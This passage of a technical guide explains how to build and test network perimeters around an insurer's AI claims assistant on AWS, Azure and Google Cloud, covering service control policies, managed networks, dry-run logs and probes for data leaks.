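| VPC endpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes, including for the Runtime and Gateway APIs |
| `aws:SourceVpc` for calls through an endpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `aws:VpceOrgID` in AWS's 2025 sample SCP | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

A policy that uses `aws:VpceOrgID` can allow requests through any VPC endpoint the organisation owns, so administrators don't have to update a list whenever they create an endpoint. AWS warns that the key can produce the wrong decision with a service that doesn't support it, and recommends `aws:SourceVpc` or `aws:SourceVpce` to cover more services. The insurer should use `aws:SourceVpc` for Bedrock unless the current list of services that support `aws:VpceOrgID` includes Bedrock.

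The lack of RCP support is more serious. AWS's edition of the list for its European Sovereign Cloud has 62 entries but includes neither Bedrock nor AgentCore. Native, a security company that sells tools for managing such policies, also found no RCP support for Bedrock when it checked on 11 August 2026 (*AWS RCP Support by Service*).

Suppose an administrator mistakenly gives the claims agent a policy that lets an outside account call it. No RCP overrides that policy. The RCP on S3 doesn't stop the agent from reading the letters, because the agent uses its own role, which belongs to the insurer. The outside caller then receives whatever the agent puts in its answer.

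To fix this, the insurer should attach a strict resource-based policy to the agent itself, which AgentCore supports. AWS published guidance in June 2026 on using such policies to let one customer of a shared agent call it from another account while restricting a second customer to calls from a VPC. The insurer should also use an SCP to control who can change these policies. AWS's template for such an SCP covers services such as Lambda and CodeBuild but lists no AgentCore action, so the insurer would have to add one.

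SCPs can also limit which models people use. AWS's example denies `bedrock:InvokeModel`, `bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream` and `bedrock:CreateModelInvocationJob` for a chosen model. The third action starts a batch job, so a policy that denied only the first two would still let people use the model through batch jobs.

Endpoint policies don't always cover every operation of a service. IAM Roles Anywhere gives temporary credentials to machines outside AWS, and until May 2026 endpoint policies covered all of its operations except `CreateSession`, which issues the credentials. AWS announced the fix in *IAM Roles Anywhere now enforces VPC endpoint policies for the CreateSession API* (2026). Customers whose endpoint policies allow only named operations now have to add `CreateSession`, or their machines won't receive credentials through the endpoint.

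### AgentCore's network modes

The Code Interpreter has three network modes, listed in AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration*:

| Mode | What the code can reach | What the mode blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `PUBLIC` | The public internet | No internet destinations |
| `SANDBOX` | Some AWS services, including S3 | General internet access |
| `VPC` | Resources that the VPC's routes and firewall rules allow | The internet, unless the customer adds a route |

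Code in "Sandbox" mode can still use S3, although the name suggests that this mode is the safest choice. The mode's description doesn't say that this access is limited to the insurer's own buckets, so the role's permissions and the SCPs have to limit it. The network SCP may also block the code from reading the claims documents, because the code's requests don't come from the insurer's VPC.

`VPC` mode suits the claims agent best, because the agent's calls to S3 and Bedrock can then go through the insurer's endpoints. AWS Config, a service that checks settings, has a rule that reports any custom code interpreter in `PUBLIC` or `SANDBOX` mode, according to AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*. The rule reports the setting after someone has made it, so the insurer should also restrict who can create interpreters.

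The network settings for a code interpreter take this form:

```json
{
  "networkMode": "VPC",
  "vpcConfig": {
    "subnets": ["subnet-AGENT"],
    "securityGroups": ["sg-AGENT"]
  }
}
```

The sample command in AWS's set-up guide uses `networkModeConfig` for the second field, but the API reference uses `vpcConfig`. If the command fails, the API reference is the better source.

AgentCore then places a network interface in the chosen subnet. A security group, AWS's firewall for network interfaces, controls the interface's connections. Agents with the same subnets and security groups share interfaces, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*. As on Google Cloud, the claims agent and the weather agent should therefore be on separate subnets, each with its own security group.

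A VPC without internet access needs endpoints for the container registry (one for its API and one for downloading images), S3 and CloudWatch Logs. The S3 endpoint policy also needs an exception, because AWS stores parts of the agent's container image in a bucket of its own:

```json
{
  "Sid": "ReadAgentImage",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::prod-REGION-starport-layer-bucket/*"
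}
```

AgentCore downloads the image again from time to time, so an agent that started normally could fail later if an administrator tightens the endpoint policy without including this statement. The exception allows only reads from a bucket that AWS owns, so the agent can't use it to send claims documents out.

The Browser needs internet access, which AWS tells customers to provide through a NAT gateway, its counterpart to Cloud NAT. Putting the agent in a "public" subnet doesn't work because its interface has only a private address. A NAT gateway doesn't check which website the agent visits, and it lets calls to other Regions bypass the endpoint policies. The insurer should not route the claims agent's traffic through the gateway. If the weather agent needs the Browser, its traffic should go through a filtering proxy or firewall before it reaches the gateway.

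## Building a network security perimeter on Azure

Azure's network security perimeter resembles Google's more than AWS's, because an administrator creates one object and adds managed services to it. But its rules are much coarser, since they can specify addresses, subscriptions and host names but not individual users or methods. The perimeter also governs only traffic through a service's public address. Outgoing traffic from AI agents needs a second control, the managed virtual network.

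Suppose the insurer builds its claims assistant on Azure. A storage account holds the letters, an Azure AI Search service holds an index of them, and Microsoft Foundry, Azure's AI platform, hosts the model. A key vault, which stores keys and passwords, holds the key that encrypts the storage account. All four belong to one subscription, roughly equivalent to a Google Cloud project.

### Profiles, associations and rules

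An association puts a resource in the perimeter and attaches it to a profile, which is a set of inbound and outbound rules. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters*, a blog series, suggests separate profiles for a storage account and its key vault. The vault has to serve only the storage account, so its profile needs no rules.

Members of a perimeter can reach one another without a rule if the caller signs in with a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for a resource. The caller still needs a role that permits the request. According to Microsoft's *Add a search service to a network security perimeter*, the perimeter can't recognise a call as internal if the search service signs in to Foundry with an API key instead. The insurer then has to write rules for the call, even though both resources are members.

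Calls that cross the boundary need one of Microsoft's three types of rule:

| Direction | What the rule names | What it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound | A range of public addresses | Any caller at those addresses |
| Inbound | A subscription | Any managed identity in the subscription |
| Outbound | A host name | Any request to that host from resources in the profile |

Host names are more useful on Azure than on Google Cloud because each Azure storage account has its own, such as `partnermodels.blob.core.windows.net`, so an outbound rule can allow only the partner's account. Microsoft's list of common outbound hosts for Foundry includes `*.blob.core.windows.net`, which covers every customer's storage account. The insurer should replace the asterisk with the partner's account name. The rule would still allow writing as well as reading, so the insurer depends on the partner to grant the insurer's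 identity a read-only role.

### What the perimeter doesn't control

A private endpoint gives a managed service an address inside the customer's virtual network. Perimeter rules don't apply to traffic that arrives this way, and Microsoft says such connections always succeed. A hijacked machine on the insurer's network could use a private endpoint to read every letter its role allows. Firewall rules and narrow roles have to limit that access.

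The perimeter also doesn't cover management operations, such as deploying a model or changing a resource's settings. The insurer should use roles to limit who can perform these operations, and especially who can edit the perimeter itself.

### The assistant's flows

| Flow | What allows it |
|---|---|
| The search service reads letters from the storage account | Membership |
| The search service calls a Foundry model while it builds the index | Membership |
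| Foundry queries the search index to answer a question | Membership |
| The storage account fetches its encryption key from the key vault | Membership |
| Staff at head office chat with the model | Inbound rule for 203.0.113.0/24 |
| A test program in the `build` subscription sends prompts | Inbound rule for the subscription |
| The search service reads a reference file from the partner's storage account | Outbound rule for the partner's host name |
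| A claims application on the insurer's network sends prompts through a private endpoint | The perimeter doesn't check it |

The first four flows require managed identities with suitable roles. The subscription rule admits every managed identity in `build`, so only roles can limit access to the one test program.

A shared access signature is a link that carries its own permission to a file. Requests that use one fail between members of the perimeter and under subscription rules. A program that relies on these links will get an authentication error, and switching it to a managed identity fixes this.

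### Starting in Learning mode

Microsoft's order of work for Foundry is to associate the resource in Learning mode, read the logs, add the fewest rules that the work needs, enforce the perimeter and then test the model. The first step takes one command for each resource:

```
az network perimeter association create \
  --name foundry-association \
  --perimeter-name claims-perimeter \
  --resource-group claims \
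  --access-mode Learning \
  --private-link-resource "{id:FOUNDRY_RESOURCE_ID}" \
  --profile "{id:PROFILE_ID}"
```

Learning mode, which Microsoft has renamed Transition mode in some places, does more than Google's dry run. Its inbound rules take effect immediately and can admit traffic. If no rule matches, Azure falls back on the resource's own firewall. The outcome also depends on the resource's `publicNetworkAccess` setting, as Microsoft's *Transition to a network security perimeter in Azure* explains:

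| Setting | No perimeter | Learning | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Enabled` | In: resource's firewall decides. Out: open | In: perimeter rules, then the firewall. Out: open | Perimeter rules only |
| `Disabled` | In: closed. Out: open | In: perimeter rules. Out: open | Perimeter rules only |
| `SecuredByPerimeter` | Closed both ways | Perimeter rules only | Perimeter rules only |

The middle row carries a risk for storage accounts that someone has deliberately closed to the public. Associating such an account with a profile that has a broad inbound rule opens it again, even in Learning mode. The insurer should check a profile's rules before attaching anything to it.

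`SecuredByPerimeter` is a good choice for new resources because it keeps them closed from creation. On a resource already in use, it would cut off traffic before anyone had read the logs. With the other two settings, outbound traffic stays open throughout Learning mode, so Microsoft warns customers to move to Enforced mode as soon as they can.

### Reading the logs and enforcing

The administrator turns on the perimeter's `allLogs` setting and sends the logs to a Log Analytics workspace, Azure's searchable log store. Entries can take up to 15 minutes to appear.

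In Learning mode, the `NspPublicInboundResourceRulesAllowed` log category records calls that the perimeter's rules would have refused but the resource's own firewall admitted. Each entry indicates a missing rule, a resource that should be a member of the perimeter, or a connection that the insurer doesn't want. A search for denied calls should find nothing in this mode, because Microsoft lists the two "denied" categories as appearing only in Enforced mode.

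Log entries for calls between perimeter members can be misleading. In Journey of the Geek's tests, the log still listed successful outbound calls under a rule called `DenyAll`. The insurer should check whether the indexing run worked before writing a rule in response to such an entry.

Enforced mode also ends the "trusted services" exception, an older firewall setting that lets in chosen Microsoft services. This improves security because the exception accepted connections from those services on behalf of any Microsoft customer, but an index that relied on it will stop updating. Updates resume once both resources are members of the perimeter and the connection uses a managed identity with the right role.

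For the final test, Microsoft suggests deploying a model or chatting with one. Chatting is the better test because deployment is a management operation and can succeed even when the rules are wrong. The tester should chat from head office over the public address, since a chat through a private endpoint would work whatever the rules were. The insurer should also rerun the indexing job, which uses different connections. If either test fails, adding the missing rule is safer than returning to Learning mode, which reopens outbound traffic.

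### Logs and backups that stop working

Enforced mode blocks a member from sending diagnostic logs, such as the record of who read which file, to a destination outside the perimeter. An outbound rule can't allow this traffic because Microsoft publishes no host name for it, so the destination has to be inside the perimeter too.

Many companies, however, keep all their logs in one central workspace, which, like any resource, can belong to only one perimeter. Perimeter links can connect that perimeter to others, but Journey of the Geek found that they were still in preview and limited to 10 per perimeter.

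If the central workspace uses Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring product, adding the workspace to any perimeter disables Sentinel's detection rules. A link wouldn't avoid this, because the workspace would still have to join a perimeter. The insurer should create a separate workspace without Sentinel for the assistant's logs.

Storage accounts in the perimeter lose some features too. Azure Backup and replication between accounts don't work, and the accounts accept only HTTPS connections, which rules out network file shares. Microsoft advises customers who need Azure Backup for an account to leave it out of the perimeter. The insurer could then disable public access to that account and use private endpoints, but it would lose the perimeter's control over outbound traffic.

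### Support for AI resources

Foundry and the older Azure OpenAI service share a resource type, `Microsoft.CognitiveServices/accounts`, but differ in a property called `kind`. Perimeter support depends on it. Microsoft's list in May 2026 gave these stages:

| Resource | Perimeter support |
|---|---|
| Foundry (`kind` is `AIServices`) | Generally available |
| Azure OpenAI (`kind` is `OpenAI`) | Public preview, not recommended for production |
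| AI Search, Storage and Key Vault | Generally available |
| Cosmos DB, a database | Public preview, not recommended for production |

Microsoft repeated the first two entries in June. Its set-up guide for Foundry still described that support as a preview in April, although Journey of the Geek had reported general availability on 23 February. The command `az network perimeter associable-resource-type list` doesn't settle such questions, because it shows the shared resource type. An administrator can read the `kind` of an existing resource and then consult the current list:

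```
az cognitiveservices account show \
  --resource-group claims --name claims-foundry --query kind
```

In the preview, fine-tuning and the assistants API may not work, and customer-managed encryption keys may not work correctly, according to Microsoft's *Add an Azure OpenAI service to a network security perimeter (preview) (classic)*. A team with an Azure OpenAI resource should upgrade to Foundry before putting real claims behind the perimeter. Microsoft says existing custom policies and role-based permissions continue to apply after the upgrade.

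Foundry's standard set-up for private agents stores their conversations in Cosmos DB. Until Cosmos DB's support for network security perimeters leaves preview, the insurer should disable public network access to the database and connect to it through a private endpoint.

### The managed virtual network for agents

The perimeter controls connections to and from the Foundry resource. An agent's own outgoing connections start on machines that Microsoft runs, and a managed virtual network can restrict those. Microsoft offers three settings:

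| Setting | What agents can reach |
|---|---|
| Disabled | The internet, unless the customer supplies its own network |
| Allow internet outbound | Any internet destination |
| Allow only approved outbound | Destinations on a list |

The insurer needs the third. An administrator can't later switch to a looser setting, so it is worth trying the list in a test resource first. The Foundry resource must also have network injection, the option that connects agents to a network, from the moment of creation. An insurer that skipped this has to create a new resource. These commands turn on the approved list and add the flood-warning site:

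```
az cognitiveservices account managed-network create \
  --resource-group claims --name weather-foundry \
  --managed-network allow_only_approved_outbound \
  --firewall-sku Standard

az cognitiveservices account managed-network outbound-rule set \
  --resource-group claims --name weather-foundry \
  --rule flood-warnings --type fqdn \
  --destination "api.floods.example"
```

The list applies to the whole Foundry resource, so every agent in it could reach the site. The weather agent should therefore have its own Foundry resource, which means paying for a second managed firewall.

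A rule can specify a host, a private endpoint or a service tag, which covers an entire Azure service. Microsoft's sample rule with the tag `Storage` would let a hijacked agent reach other customers' storage accounts. A private endpoint rule covers a single account, so it is the safer way to give an agent access to its data. Host rules work only on ports 80 and 443.

The two controls stop different attacks:

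| Attack | Perimeter in Enforced mode | Managed network with an approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the internet reads letters with a stolen storage key | Denies | Doesn't apply |
| Someone adds an indexing step that sends letters to an outside server | Denies | Doesn't apply |
| A hijacked agent connects to an unapproved website | Doesn't apply | Blocks |
| A hijacked agent copies letters to a stranger's storage account | Doesn't apply | Blocks, unless a wildcard or service tag covers the account |
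| A hijacked agent reads unrelated claims through a private endpoint | Doesn't apply | Allows |

Only the agent's role, or a lookup tool limited to one claim, can stop the last attack.

The managed network doesn't yet log outbound traffic, so the insurer couldn't see which sites a hijacked agent had tried to reach. The insurer could instead connect agents to its own virtual network and send their traffic through its firewall, which can keep logs. Microsoft's *Set up private networking for Foundry Agent Service* warns against decryption that adds a self-signed certificate, so approved paths and tenant restrictions, which depend on decryption, may not work for this traffic.

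That firewall also cannot easily distinguish one agent's traffic from another's. Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking* explains that each project's tool calls leave through that project's proxy, and that several proxies can share one address. Separate Foundry resources avoid the problem because each must have its own subnet.

*Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a newer, agent-level option. An administrator attaches an outbound policy to a hosted agent, meaning one that runs from the customer's own container image. The administrator can observe the agent's calls in Audit mode before applying the policy in Enforced mode.

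### Limits on end-to-end isolation

In mid-April 2026, Microsoft stated that the new Foundry portal didn't support end-to-end network isolation. By June, Microsoft had softened the wording to "aren't fully supported" but still directed customers to the classic portal, the software development kit (SDK) or the command line. Agents in the classic portal can't use a search service that is closed to the public. The newer agents can, and the SDK and command line can create them, so these tools are the best option for the claims assistant. The agent must connect to the search service with a managed identity, because Microsoft doesn't support keys over the private connection.

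Other limits apply whichever route the insurer takes. Microsoft's list from late April included these:

| Feature | Limit | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, which record an agent's steps | No support for a private monitoring resource | Have the application keep its own log |
| Workflow agents | No outbound isolation through a virtual network | Use another type of agent |
| File search, browser automation and computer use | Not supported with isolation | Use AI Search for documents |
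| Hosted agents | Their container registry must stay reachable from the internet | Restrict who can read it, and keep claims data out of images |
| Bing, web search and SharePoint tools | Work, but over public endpoints | Block them with Azure Policy |

Microsoft may announce support for a tool before this list shows it. In March, Microsoft (2026) included agents from Fabric, its data analytics platform, among the tools that could use private connections, but the April list marked them as unsupported.

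Public search tools are the most serious risk for the claims agent, because the private network wouldn't stop a search query containing a claimant's details from getting out. Azure Policy, which enforces rules on how people configure resources, can block these tools for everyone, so a developer can't add one to the claims agent by mistake.

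## Testing whether the perimeter covers every path

A perimeter can fail by blocking legitimate work or by letting data out, and the insurer has to test for each separately. A dry run shows which legitimate calls the perimeter would block, but someone has to try sending data out to learn whether it can leave.

### Finding what the perimeter would break

So far, `ClaimsPerimeter` exists only as a dry run. It doesn't block any requests and, unlike Azure's Learning mode, doesn't grant any access, so the assistant can run normally while the insurer collects a record of violations.

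Google Cloud records each violation in a policy log. The insurer can copy the entries to a BigQuery dataset with a sink, which forwards chosen log entries:

```
gcloud logging sinks create perimeter-violations \
  bigquery.googleapis.com/projects/claims-ai/datasets/perimeter_logs \
  --project=claims-ai \
  --log-filter='log_id("cloudaudit.googleapis.com/policy")'
```

`claims-data` needs its own sink, and each sink's account needs permission to write to the dataset. The dataset should be inside the perimeter. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot common issues* describes a log export that fails because its destination is outside the perimeter. Such an export would keep working during a dry run but stop on the day of enforcement, and the empty table might then be mistaken for a sign that there were no violations.

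Next, the application team runs every use case in the flow inventory at an agreed time. Google Cloud asks for tests to cover all code that might call its APIs, which includes jobs that rarely run. The insurer should start its monthly claims report by hand, or keep the dry run going past the end of a month.

This query groups the violations by identity, method, origin and reason:

```sql
SELECT
  protopayload_auditlog.authenticationInfo.principalEmail AS caller,
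  protopayload_auditlog.methodName AS method,
  protopayload_auditlog.requestMetadata.callerIp AS origin,
  JSON_VALUE(protopayload_auditlog.metadataJson, '$.violationReason') AS reason,
  COUNT(*) AS violations
FROM `claims-ai.perimeter_logs.cloudaudit_googleapis_com_policy_*`
WHERE JSON_VALUE(protopayload_auditlog.metadataJson, '$.dryRun') = 'true'
GROUP BY caller, method, origin, reason
ORDER BY violations DESC
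```

The bottom of the list deserves as much attention as the top, because a monthly job may appear there with a count of one.

Google Cloud describes starting with no ingress or egress rules, so that the log captures every method a program calls. Elsewhere, it recommends adding known callers at the start to reduce the number of log entries reviewers must read. The insurer can combine the two approaches by loading all its rules except the deployment rule, which still has a placeholder for the method name.

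The results might look like this:

| Caller | Reason in the log | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment account in `build` | `NETWORK_NOT_IN_SAME_SERVICE_PERIMETER` | Put the logged methods in the deployment rule |
| Reporting account in the finance project | `NETWORK_NOT_IN_SAME_SERVICE_PERIMETER` | Move the report into `claims-data` |
| Import job, writing to the partner's bucket | `NETWORK_NOT_IN_SAME_SERVICE_PERIMETER` | Add no rule, and change the job |
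| Analyst working from home | `NO_MATCHING_ACCESS_LEVEL` | Add no rule unless the insurer wants to allow home working |
| Scanning account of Security Command Center, Google's service for finding security weaknesses | `NO_MATCHING_ACCESS_LEVEL` | Write an ingress rule for that account |

The insurer could easily overlook the scanner because nobody on the claims team uses it. Without a rule allowing it access, enforcing the perimeter would block the scanner from the projects that most need scanning.

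After adding rules to the dry run, the team repeats the use cases. One command can set off several internal operations, each with its own check, so fixing one violation may reveal another. Google Cloud advises continuing until all violations cease. That is good advice for calls the team wants to allow, but the import job's writes should keep appearing in the log until someone changes the job, because adding a rule to allow them would open a route to the partner.

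The insurer can then enforce the configuration:

```
gcloud access-context-manager perimeters dry-run enforce ClaimsPerimeter \
  --policy=POLICY_NUMBER
```

A similar command, `enforce-all`, applies every modified dry run in the access policy, including other teams' unfinished work.

Enforcing a dry run can also undo an emergency fix. According to Google Cloud's *Dry run mode for service perimeters*, once someone edits a perimeter's dry run configuration, later changes to the enforced configuration no longer carry over to it. Enforcing the dry run then replaces the existing enforced configuration, according to Google Cloud's *Manage dry run configurations*. If an administrator deletes a dangerous egress rule from the enforced perimeter and a colleague later enforces an older dry run that still contains it, the rule comes back. Comparing the two configurations before each enforcement prevents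 this.

### Reading a violation

Suppose the administrator has listed the accessible services by name, in order to leave out OS Login, and has forgotten Secret Manager. The indexing job runs on a machine in `claims-net` and fetches a password from Secret Manager. This invented entry shows the main fields that the dry run would log:

```yaml
timestamp: "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z"
severity: "ERROR"
protoPayload:
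  serviceName: "secretmanager.googleapis.com"
  methodName: "google.cloud.secretmanager.v1.SecretManagerService.AccessSecretVersion"
  resourceName: "projects/2222"
  authenticationInfo:
    principalEmail: "indexing-job@claims-ai.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
  requestMetadata:
    callerIp: "10.40.3.7"
    callerNetwork: "//compute.googleapis.com/projects/claims-ai/global/networks/claims-net"
  metadata:
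    dryRun: true
    violationReason: "SERVICE_NOT_ALLOWED_FROM_VPC"
    vpcServiceControlsUniqueId: "UNIQUE_ID"
    securityPolicyInfo:
      servicePerimeterName: "accessPolicies/POLICY_NUMBER/servicePerimeters/ClaimsPerimeter"
```

Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls audit logging* defines the fields:

| Field | Meaning in this entry |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the job made the call |
| `severity` | `ERROR`, even though the dry run let the call through |
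| `serviceName` | The job called Secret Manager |
| `methodName` | It asked to read a stored secret |
| `resourceName` | The secret belongs to project 2222, which is `claims-ai` |
| `principalEmail` | The caller was the indexing job's service account |
| `callerIp` and `callerNetwork` | The call came from a machine on `claims-net` |
| `dryRun` | The perimeter only logged the call |
| `violationReason` | The accessible-services list doesn't include Secret Manager |
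| `vpcServiceControlsUniqueId` | An identifier for looking up this violation |
| `servicePerimeterName` | The perimeter whose settings the call violated |

The caller and the secret are both inside the perimeter, so an ingress or egress rule wouldn't help. The administrator has to add the service to the list:

```
gcloud access-context-manager perimeters dry-run update ClaimsPerimeter \
  --add-vpc-allowed-services=secretmanager.googleapis.com \
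  --policy=POLICY_NUMBER
```

Google's own example for this error uses `perimeters update` without `dry-run`, which changes the enforced perimeter.

When a call crosses the boundary, the log entry also has an `ingressViolations` or `egressViolations` block. In Google's *VPC Service Controls Basic Tutorial II*, someone inside a perimeter tries to list the files in a bucket outside it. The egress block lists the project on the caller's side as the source and the bucket's project as the target, which is most of what an administrator needs to write an egress rule.

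Other fields can mislead:

| Entry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The method is `google.storage.BillingRequiredRead` | The program may have been writing a file |
| The service is BigQuery, but nobody ran a query | A log export was writing to a BigQuery table |
| `callerIp` is `private` | The call came from inside Google's network, often from another Google service |
| The entry has no email address | The caller also lacked IAM permission, and Google removed the address |
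| The target begins with `projects/0/buckets` | The bucket doesn't exist |

The first of these matters when someone searches the log for attempts to send data out, because a search for write methods would miss the call. Google's sample entries date from 2018, so current entries may describe the operation more accurately.

Google also offers a violation analyser, which takes the unique ID and shows how each part of the perimeter treats the call. BlackLine, a financial software company, says the analyser has made repairs much faster because staff no longer need to write log queries (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud adds VPC security tools for BlackLine*). Google Cloud warns that the analyser uses the current rules, not those in force when the violation happened. Its result may also be wrong if a rule lists individual permissions, as the insurer's rule for BigQuery analysts does.

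### What a clean dry run can miss

The loosest rules produce the cleanest dry run, because the calls they admit leave no violation.

Even with narrow rules, a dry run logs only the calls made while it is running. The insurer's use cases don't test the theft of medical reports, so a log with no violations doesn't show whether theft would succeed. The perimeter also never checks calls to unsupported services, websites or database addresses, so neither dry-run nor enforced mode records them as violations.

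On a perimeter that is already in force, Google Cloud applies the enforced rules first. It logs a dry-run violation only if the enforced rules allow a call and the trial rules would deny it:

| Enforced rules | Trial rules | Dry-run violation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | None |
| Allow | Deny | Logged |
| Deny | Allow | None |
| Deny | Deny | None |

A dry run is therefore useful for tightening a perimeter but not for checking whether a new rule will let a blocked program through. To check that, the administrator can open the existing denial in the violation analyser and compare the enforced result with the dry-run result.

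The dry run does not cover moving API names to the restricted address range. This DNS change takes effect immediately, and a program that depends on an unsupported service will fail without an entry in the dry-run log. Google Cloud advises customers to check that the range supports every service they need before they switch.

Access levels have no dry run. If an administrator adds a new office's addresses to `head_office`, every enforced rule that uses the access level starts admitting requests from that office. To test the change first, the administrator has to make it in a copy, such as `head_office_trial`, and use the copy in the dry run's rules.

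### Fifteen attempts to send a file out

The insurer can test for leaks by trying to send marker files to destinations its team sets up in project 7777, which belongs to the insurer but is outside the perimeter. Each marker is a line of text with a unique label and no claims data. Keeping the destinations within the insurer's own organisation avoids a false result if another policy already blocks access to other companies' resources.

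The test starts from the claims agent, a training job that uses peering, and a notebook on `claims-net`. Each sends a marker to five types of destination, for a total of 3 × 5 = 15 probes. None should arrive:

| Destination | Claims agent | Training job | Notebook | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Storage bucket in 7777 | Denied | Denied | Denied | Perimeter |
| BigQuery table in 7777 | Denied | Denied | Denied | Perimeter |
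| Developer Gemini API, with a key from 7777 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Restricted address range and network controls |
| Test website on the internet | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Firewall rules and missing routes |
| Test database at a public address | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Firewall rules and missing routes |

A dry run could have logged only the six probes in the first two rows, and only if someone had sent them during the run. The other nine never reach a perimeter check.

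The team should send those six during the dry run as well as after enforcement. During the dry run, the marker should arrive and a violation should appear. This confirms that the account, permissions and destination all work. After enforcement, the same command should fail:

```
echo "perimeter test: notebook to bucket" > marker.txt
gcloud storage cp marker.txt gs://claims-perimeter-test/
```

A failure proves little without the earlier success, because the service account might lack permission to write to the bucket, or someone might have mistyped the bucket's name. The team can confirm that the destinations for the nine network probes work by sending the same requests from a machine in `build` that has internet access.

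The error helps to identify which control stopped a probe:

| Result | Likely control |
|---|---|
| `Request violates VPC Service Controls` or `Request is prohibited by organization's policy` | Perimeter |
| A message that the service isn't available on Google's restricted addresses | Restricted range |
| A message that mentions `constraints/gcp.restrictServiceUsage` | An organisation policy on which services a project may use |
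| A timeout, or a message that the network is unreachable | Firewall or missing route |
| `Permission denied while writing data`, from a BigQuery export | IAM or the perimeter, depending on what the policy log shows |

The perimeter messages come from Google Cloud's *Retrieve VPC Service Controls errors from audit logs*. The organisation policy needs particular care because it can make an open path look blocked. In Google Cloud's tutorial *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter for a Virtual Private Cloud*, such a policy stops a project from using its own Cloud Storage buckets, but a machine in the project can still read an outside bucket that an egress rule allows.

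For the agent's five probes, the team should add a temporary tool that sends the marker directly. Prompting the agent to leak a file would test the model instead of the perimeter. If the model refuses, the network may still be open, and a different prompt might succeed later. Where a rule names the agent, the team has to add the tool to the original agent, because a copy could have a different identity.

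Three of the network probes are especially likely to reveal a fault:

| Probe that succeeds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent to test website | The agent is older than the perimeter | Deploy it again and delete the old one |
| Training job to test website | The peering control is off, or head office advertises a default route | Turn on the control, or stop advertising the route |
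| Notebook to developer Gemini API | The firewall allows the private range for custom kernels | Move those notebooks away from claims data |

After the tests, the team should remove the temporary tool, the API key and the accounts' access to project 7777. Otherwise, the team will leave in place some of the access a thief would need.

### Calls from outside and calls that should work

The probes all start inside the perimeter, so they don't show whether a stolen credential works from elsewhere. Google's tutorial tests this from Cloud Shell, a command line in the browser that runs outside the customer's perimeter. The insurer can do the same, and can test the permitted flows on the same day:

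| Caller and request | From | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Test account downloads a marker from `claims-data` | Cloud Shell | Denied |
| Test account sends the model a prompt | Cloud Shell | Denied |
| Analyst queries the claims tables | Home | Denied |
| Analyst queries the claims tables | Head office | Works |
| Analyst downloads a marker from `claims-data` | Head office | Denied |
| Data scientist tests the model | Head office | Works |
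| Deployment account installs the agent | `build` | Works |
| Another service account tries to install the agent | `build` | Denied |
| Import job reads the partner's model file | `claims-ai` | Works |
| Import job lists the partner's bucket | `claims-ai` | Denied |
| Indexing job reads a test letter | `claims-ai` | Works |
| Claims agent answers a question about a test claim | `claims-ai` | Works |
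| Monthly report queries the claims tables | `claims-data` | Works |

Every caller needs IAM permission for the request, including the requests that should fail.

Several of these tests differ from a permitted call in only one respect, so they find loose rules that a wholly unapproved call would miss. The analyst at head office has an approved identity and address but requests a service that isn't permitted. Listing the partner's bucket uses an approved account and project but a method that isn't permitted. Google's tutorial includes a similar check, in which a machine can read a file in an outside bucket but can't list the bucket's contents. The listing test also avoids writing anything to the partner's bucket, though the insurer should still tell the partner about it.

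After a query from head office succeeds, the insurer should also test what the analyst can do with the results. Google Cloud explains that BigQuery's web console keeps query results in the browser, where a person can save them to a file or to Google Drive. Google suggests removing the `bigquery.tables.export` permission, which disables all the export options. The insurer should then check that analysts can't save their results and that the change doesn't break any report that depends on exports.

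Changes to a perimeter can take up to 30 minutes to take effect, and Google Cloud warns that the perimeter may block requests during this time. A test run too early can therefore be misleading, whether the request is denied or succeeds. The team should wait 30 minutes after each change before testing and record the time of every test.

### Measuring coverage

A simple measure of progress is:

**Coverage = paths tested ÷ paths in the inventory**

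Here, a path is one origin paired with one type of destination. If the insurer has listed 15 paths and tested them all, its coverage is 100%.

Now suppose the team forgot the machines that build the indexing function. These could send data to the same five types of destination, so there are actually 20 paths and the true coverage is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If the team also forgot one type of destination, such as a message queue in an outside project, there are 4 × 6 = 24 paths and the true coverage falls to 62.5%, though the team would still have reported 100% in both cases.

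A team can also raise its score by deleting difficult paths from the inventory. If it has tested 12 of 15 paths, removing the other three raises the score from 80% to 100%. The inventory should therefore record who removed each path and why.

Coverage counts the paths tested, whether or not they were blocked. If the notebook reaches the developer Gemini API, the insurer has tested all 15 paths but blocked only 14. The whole archive could leak through the one open path, so the list of failed and untested paths is more useful than the coverage percentage.

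The insurer can look for missing paths by comparing its inventory with the service accounts, enabled APIs and network attachments in both projects. Someone who didn't write the inventory should make the comparison. The insurer can also use Google Cloud's perimeter recommender to find sensitive services missing from the inventory.

Passing an audit is much weaker evidence that a perimeter covers every path. Cloudaware's *3.8 Ensure VPC Service Controls Is Enabled for Supported Google Cloud Services* reproduces a check from a widely used security benchmark. An auditor must verify by hand that the organisation has configured perimeters for supported services. An insurer whose perimeter has an overly broad egress rule might well pass.

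### When to test again

Each result applies to the configuration on the day of the test. These changes should trigger new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| An ingress or egress rule | The permitted call and the near misses for that rule |
| An access level | Every outside test that depends on it |
| The restricted or accessible services | The six perimeter probes, and calls to the affected service |
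| A project joins or leaves the perimeter | All tests that involve the project |
| A new agent, training job or notebook environment | All five destinations from the new origin |
| A new tool for an existing agent | That agent's five probes, and a test of the tool |
| DNS, firewall rules, routes or peering | The nine network probes |
| The members of a group that a rule names | The outside tests for that rule |
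| Google adds or withdraws perimeter support for a service | Calls to that service |

This command lists the past day's changes to perimeters and access levels, and an alert can use the same filter:

```
gcloud logging read \
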